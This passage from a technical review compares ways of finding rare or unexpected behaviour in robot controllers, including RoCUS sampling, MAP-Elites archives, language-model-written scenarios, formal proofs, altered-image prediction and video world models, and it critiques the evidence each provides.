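A simpler method is to run the controller on $N$ random tasks and keep the $k$ whose values are closest to the target. Zhou and colleagues tried this on the dynamical system in the arena to find straight runs. The selected layouts lacked the clear corridor along the diagonal when $N$ was small. With a large $N$, they showed a completely open corridor, without the slight excess of obstacles at its ends that RoCUS had found. The researchers also object that the cut-off treats all selected tasks alike and that the method wastes the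 other $N-k$ runs.

The selection becomes more extreme only if $N$ grows faster than $k$. If $k$ is always a tenth of $N$, the selected values in the uniform example lie below 0.1 and average 0.05, compared with 0.046 for RoCUS. The two methods then find nearly the same tasks.

RoCUS has a clearer advantage when the behaviour is rare. With a volume of 0.1, 10,000 random runs yield 1,000 independent tasks, while RoCUS yields 5,000 tasks, though successive ones are similar. With a volume of 0.001, the same number of random runs yields only 10 tasks. But the engineer must then know where the most extreme 0.1% of values begin in order to set $\sigma$, and estimating this also takes thousands of random runs.

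### Other approaches

The alternatives to RoCUS differ in what an engineer has to supply and in what they can overlook.

| Approach | Needs | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Quality-diversity search | A simulator, a score for failure, features to vary | How likely each failure is |
| Scenarios from language models | A simulator, a written description of the robot and its surroundings | Layouts unlike those the models tend to write |
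| Formal verification | A mathematical description of the controller and its surroundings, an exact property to prove | Anything outside the description |
| Altered images | A policy that uses cameras, ordinary images | Changes that a camera cannot detect |
| Learned world models | Many recordings of robots and their commands | Details of contact, and how a policy fails |

### An archive of failures

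*Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) reviews methods that search for many different failures at once. In its example, a robot arm helps a person steam vegetables and puts the pot back on the stove after the person empties it. Tests with users go well, but in one home the stove is far from the sink, and one day the user forgets to pour out the boiling water. With its arm stretched out, the robot reaches its torque limits and drops the pot.

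To find such cases in simulation, the engineer chooses features to vary, such as how rationally the user behaves and how far the pot is from the stove. A grid called an archive has one cell for each combination of their values. The MAP-Elites algorithm picks a stored scenario, changes it at random, runs it, and stores the new scenario if its cell is empty or contains a milder failure.

A later algorithm, CMA-ME, favours the changes that improve the archive most. Replacing a failure scored 0.6 with one scored 0.9 counts as an improvement of 0.3, while adding a failure scored 0.5 to an empty cell counts as 0.5, so the search moves towards combinations it has not yet covered.

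Random scenarios would rarely reach some of these cells. If ten objects land at random on a table, the chance that all ten land in the same quarter of it is about one in 262,000. An archive therefore needs careful reading, because it contains one severe failure per cell even if that failure would almost never occur in use. If two different failures belong in the same cell, the archive keeps only the worse one.

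Generated scenes must also be realistic. For example, the pot must be within the robot's reach. Nikolaidis and his collaborators generate scenes with a neural network trained on examples made by people, then use an optimisation program to make the smallest edits that satisfy such constraints.

### Scenarios written by language models

Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, used language models to write test scenarios for a simulated robot, running everything on a laptop. The robot, trained with PPO, had to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in order while avoiding obstacles. One model proposes layouts, another criticises them, and the first revises them. The simulation then runs each layout 50 times. If the robot does badly, the first model writes similar layouts. Otherwise, it writes layouts that differ from the recent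 ones.

The researchers compared 512 layouts from language models with 512 random layouts from each of two generators. The robot completed fewer runs and collided more often in the language models' layouts. In one of the worst, which had a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point, it collided 144 times in 50 runs.

This does not show that the models found especially revealing layouts. They usually used ten obstacles and twenty tiles, the most allowed, while the random generators varied both numbers. More obstacles would cause more collisions wherever they stood, so random layouts with the same numbers of obstacles and tiles would be a fairer comparison. The models also tended to put obstacles along the eight main compass directions. Hodge and colleagues acknowledge that the models' layouts cover a narrower range, and recommend using both model-generated and random layouts.

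The tests revealed a behaviour that the reward discourages. When obstacles boxed the robot in, it either kept trying to get out until time ran out or pushed an obstacle out of the way.

### Proof instead of search

In formal verification, an engineer proves that a property holds for every state in some region. Suppose a hand moves along a line towards a target, and the table ends at 1 m. At each step, the policy should cover a tenth of the remaining distance, and the engineer has shown that its command is never wrong by more than 1 cm. If the hand is at 0.95 m or less and the target at 0.8 m or less, the next position is at most

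$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.01 = 0.945\ \text{m}.$$

A hand that starts below 0.95 m therefore never passes it. This calculation covers infinitely many runs, which testing cannot do. If targets can be as far as 0.9 m, the calculation gives 0.955 m and the proof fails, though the hand might never pass 0.95 m.

The proof covers only what the engineer has described. The guarantee for the dynamical system held for a moving point, but the Panda's arm still got stuck at the divider. Hodge and colleagues similarly say that statistical models of a robot have to be accurate over its whole range of operation. They add that formal tools can generate test scenarios as well as proofs.

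### Predicting failure from altered images

The method of Majumdar and colleagues needs no runs under the new conditions, either real or simulated:

1. Take images from the start of ordinary runs, and have an image-editing model change one factor, such as the lighting. A second model discards edits that do not match the instruction.
2. Feed the edited images to the policy, and measure how far its internal representation of each one is from those of ordinary images.
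3. Flag every image beyond a threshold. The threshold is the distance at which the share of ordinary images flagged equals the policy's ordinary failure rate.
4. Subtract the share of edited images flagged from 1 to get the predicted success rate.

A policy that normally succeeds 65% of the time has a threshold that flags 35% of ordinary images. If blue lighting raises the share of flagged images to 90%, the predicted success rate is 10%.

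The researchers tested two policies under twelve changed conditions, with at least 20 real trials for each combination. Predicted and real success rates differed by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. The rank correlations between predicted and real difficulty were 0.8 and 0.7, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Majumdar and colleagues consider both errors roughly within the noise of 20 trials. That is plausible for the 10-point error, but sampling error in 20 trials produces an average difference of at most 9 points, so about half of the 19-point error probably has another cause.

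The errors may come from the assumption that unusual images lead to failure. When the researchers used real images of the changed conditions instead of edited ones, the average errors were 20 and 21 points. Imperfect editing therefore does not seem to be the main problem, although this test used only about a fifth as many images.

The predictions were still good enough to guide training. Adding about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predictions raised success in those conditions by a factor of 2 to 7. But the method predicts only whether the policy will succeed, not what it will do when it fails. It would also fail to detect that an object had become heavier if the object looked the same.

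### Running a policy inside a video model

A world model here is a neural network that predicts the next camera images from the current ones and the robot's commands. A policy can act inside it, responding to the predicted images as if they were real. A team at Google DeepMind further trained the video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings and used it to test eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot (*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, 2025). Each run lasted 8 seconds, and people judged success from the generated video. The team compared the predictions with the results of more than 1,600 real trials.

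Two measures of agreement are common in this work. Pearson correlation is 1 when predicted and real success rates lie on a rising straight line, even if the rates differ. Predictions of 40%, 30% and 20% therefore correlate perfectly with real rates of 80%, 60% and 40%. Mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures ranking errors. It finds the largest gap in real success rate between each policy and any policy it is ranked against in the wrong order, then averages these gaps over all policies. If three policies really succeed 60%, 55% and 30% of the time and the prediction swaps the first two, the MMRV is about 0.03.

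The Veo predictions ranked the eight policies accurately but were too low in absolute terms. For the best policy, the team also edited the scene to change the background, add small or large soft toys, or introduce an unfamiliar object to handle, then built the same scenes in reality. Across these changes, the correlation between predicted and real results was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. With so few conditions, this correlation is not significant at the usual 5% level, so the evidence is encouraging but weak.

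Other groups report similar or closer agreement. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88, with 20 real and 50 simulated runs per policy. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies, with an MMRV of 0.002. In that test, however, the world model received the first image and each policy's sequence of commands. The policies did not react to the generated images, so small errors in them could not change the policies' next actions.

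The direction of the error also varies. Unlike Veo, both world models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they really were. In *DreamTrue* (2026), baseline world models showed failed grasps as completed. The paper's improved model cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a conventional simulator. An engineer therefore has to measure each world model's error before correcting for it.

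*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models using 324,000 generated segments, with 20 to 30 segments making up a full episode. Prediction quality depended mainly on whether the generated motion kept following the robot's commands over a long run, and less on short-term visual realism.

Agreement on success rates is also weak evidence that a world model reproduces a policy's behaviour. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared how policies failed in seven world models and in reference environments. In one example, the robot in the reference environment grasped a cloth and dropped it, while the robot in the generated video reached for the basket instead. Both runs count as failures, but they need different fixes. On one set of simulated two-armed tasks, the models' estimates of how often each type of failure occurred were off by an average of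 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Even the model that best tracked success rates was poor at predicting the stage at which different policies failed. When a small change to the scene sharply reduced success, the models underestimated the drop in 95.2% of cases.

World models are most useful for tests that would be dangerous in reality. When the Google DeepMind team told the policy to grab a red block quickly, the gripper touched a person's hand in the generated video. When they told it to close a laptop, it closed the lid even though scissors were lying on the keyboard. The team reproduced both behaviours with real props. They do not report how many predicted behaviours did not recur in reality, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

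### Behaviour that nobody named

RoCUS finds a behaviour only if someone has written a measure for it. For example, a search based on the hand's path can miss a recurring elbow movement. Quality-diversity search has the same limitation because the engineer chooses both the failure score and the features.

People who watch the runs can notice behaviour that nobody measured. The Google DeepMind team saw that their policy went for a more familiar banana when told to put an unfamiliar brush in a bowl. But a person can watch only a small fraction of 10,000 runs, and a slight tendency is easy to overlook.

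As a partial remedy, Zhou and colleagues suggest defining measures on pairs of controllers. If the measure is the distance between an old and a new version's trajectories on the same task, a search will find the tasks on which the two versions differ most. The engineer does not need to know in advance what the difference will be, but the search will not reveal behaviour that both versions share.

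A simulator may also leave out whatever causes a behaviour on the real robot. The policy that made a real Franka arm swing back and forth around its targets did well in simulation, so a search there would probably have missed the swinging. Adding noise to the commands, as Yin and colleagues did to choose among seeds, accounts for only some of these causes. RoCUS can run on a real robot because it needs only the results of runs. At 10 seconds per reach, 10,000 samples would take about 28 hours, which is feasible for an arm in a laboratory but not for a car among pedestrians.

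### No cases in 2,000 targets

A test can also end without finding the behaviour. Zhou and colleagues tested the trained network on 2,000 targets and saw no illegible motion. If such motions have a true rate of $p$ and the targets are independent, the chance of seeing none is $(1-p)^{2000}$. This equals 5% when $p$ is about 0.0015, so the rate is below 0.15% with 95% confidence. When no test shows the behaviour, this 95% bound is about 3 divided by the number of tests.

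A robot that makes 1,000 reaches a day could therefore still make one or two illegible motions daily. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take 3 million reaches without an illegible motion, or roughly two to five weeks at the speed of the searches above.

The calculation assumes that the targets were drawn independently from the task distribution, which Zhou and colleagues do not state. If the targets came from RoCUS, successive ones would be similar and the formula would not apply. Finding no illegible motions would then be reassuring for a different reason, because the search would have been aimed at finding them.

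The bound also holds only for one network, one distribution of targets and one narrow measure of legibility. Training with a new seed produces a different network, and moving the table changes the distribution of targets, so the count has to restart from zero after either change.

### Patterns that averages hide

The main argument for searching despite these limits is that examples reveal patterns that averages hide. The planner's bias towards the left on the Panda arm is a good test of this argument. An average over all targets does not show the bias, but separate averages for left and right targets probably would. An engineer has to think of that split, and the samples from RoCUS suggested it. But a target has only three coordinates, so a plot of a few hundred random reaches might have suggested it too.

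The argument is stronger for the square arena. A layout there has 30 coordinates, two for each of 15 obstacle points, which is too many to plot and see which layouts lead to straight runs. Even so, keeping the top $k$ of a large number of runs revealed the open corridor. Only finding the obstacles at its ends required the more careful sampling.

The imitation network's average deviation from the diagonal could not show its preference for the left, because the measure treats deviations to the left and right the same. A signed measure might have shown the preference without a search.

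Zhang and colleagues provide independent evidence that averages can hide important differences. They sorted failures into types and stages, and found that world models with good agreement on success rates still misrepresented the failures. This sorting also requires someone to choose the categories.

The evidence therefore supports the claim about averages more than it supports any one search method. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether people understand a controller better after seeing the RoCUS samples. One could test this by giving some engineers those samples and others the same number of random runs with averages broken down by side, then asking both groups to predict what the robot will do on new tasks.
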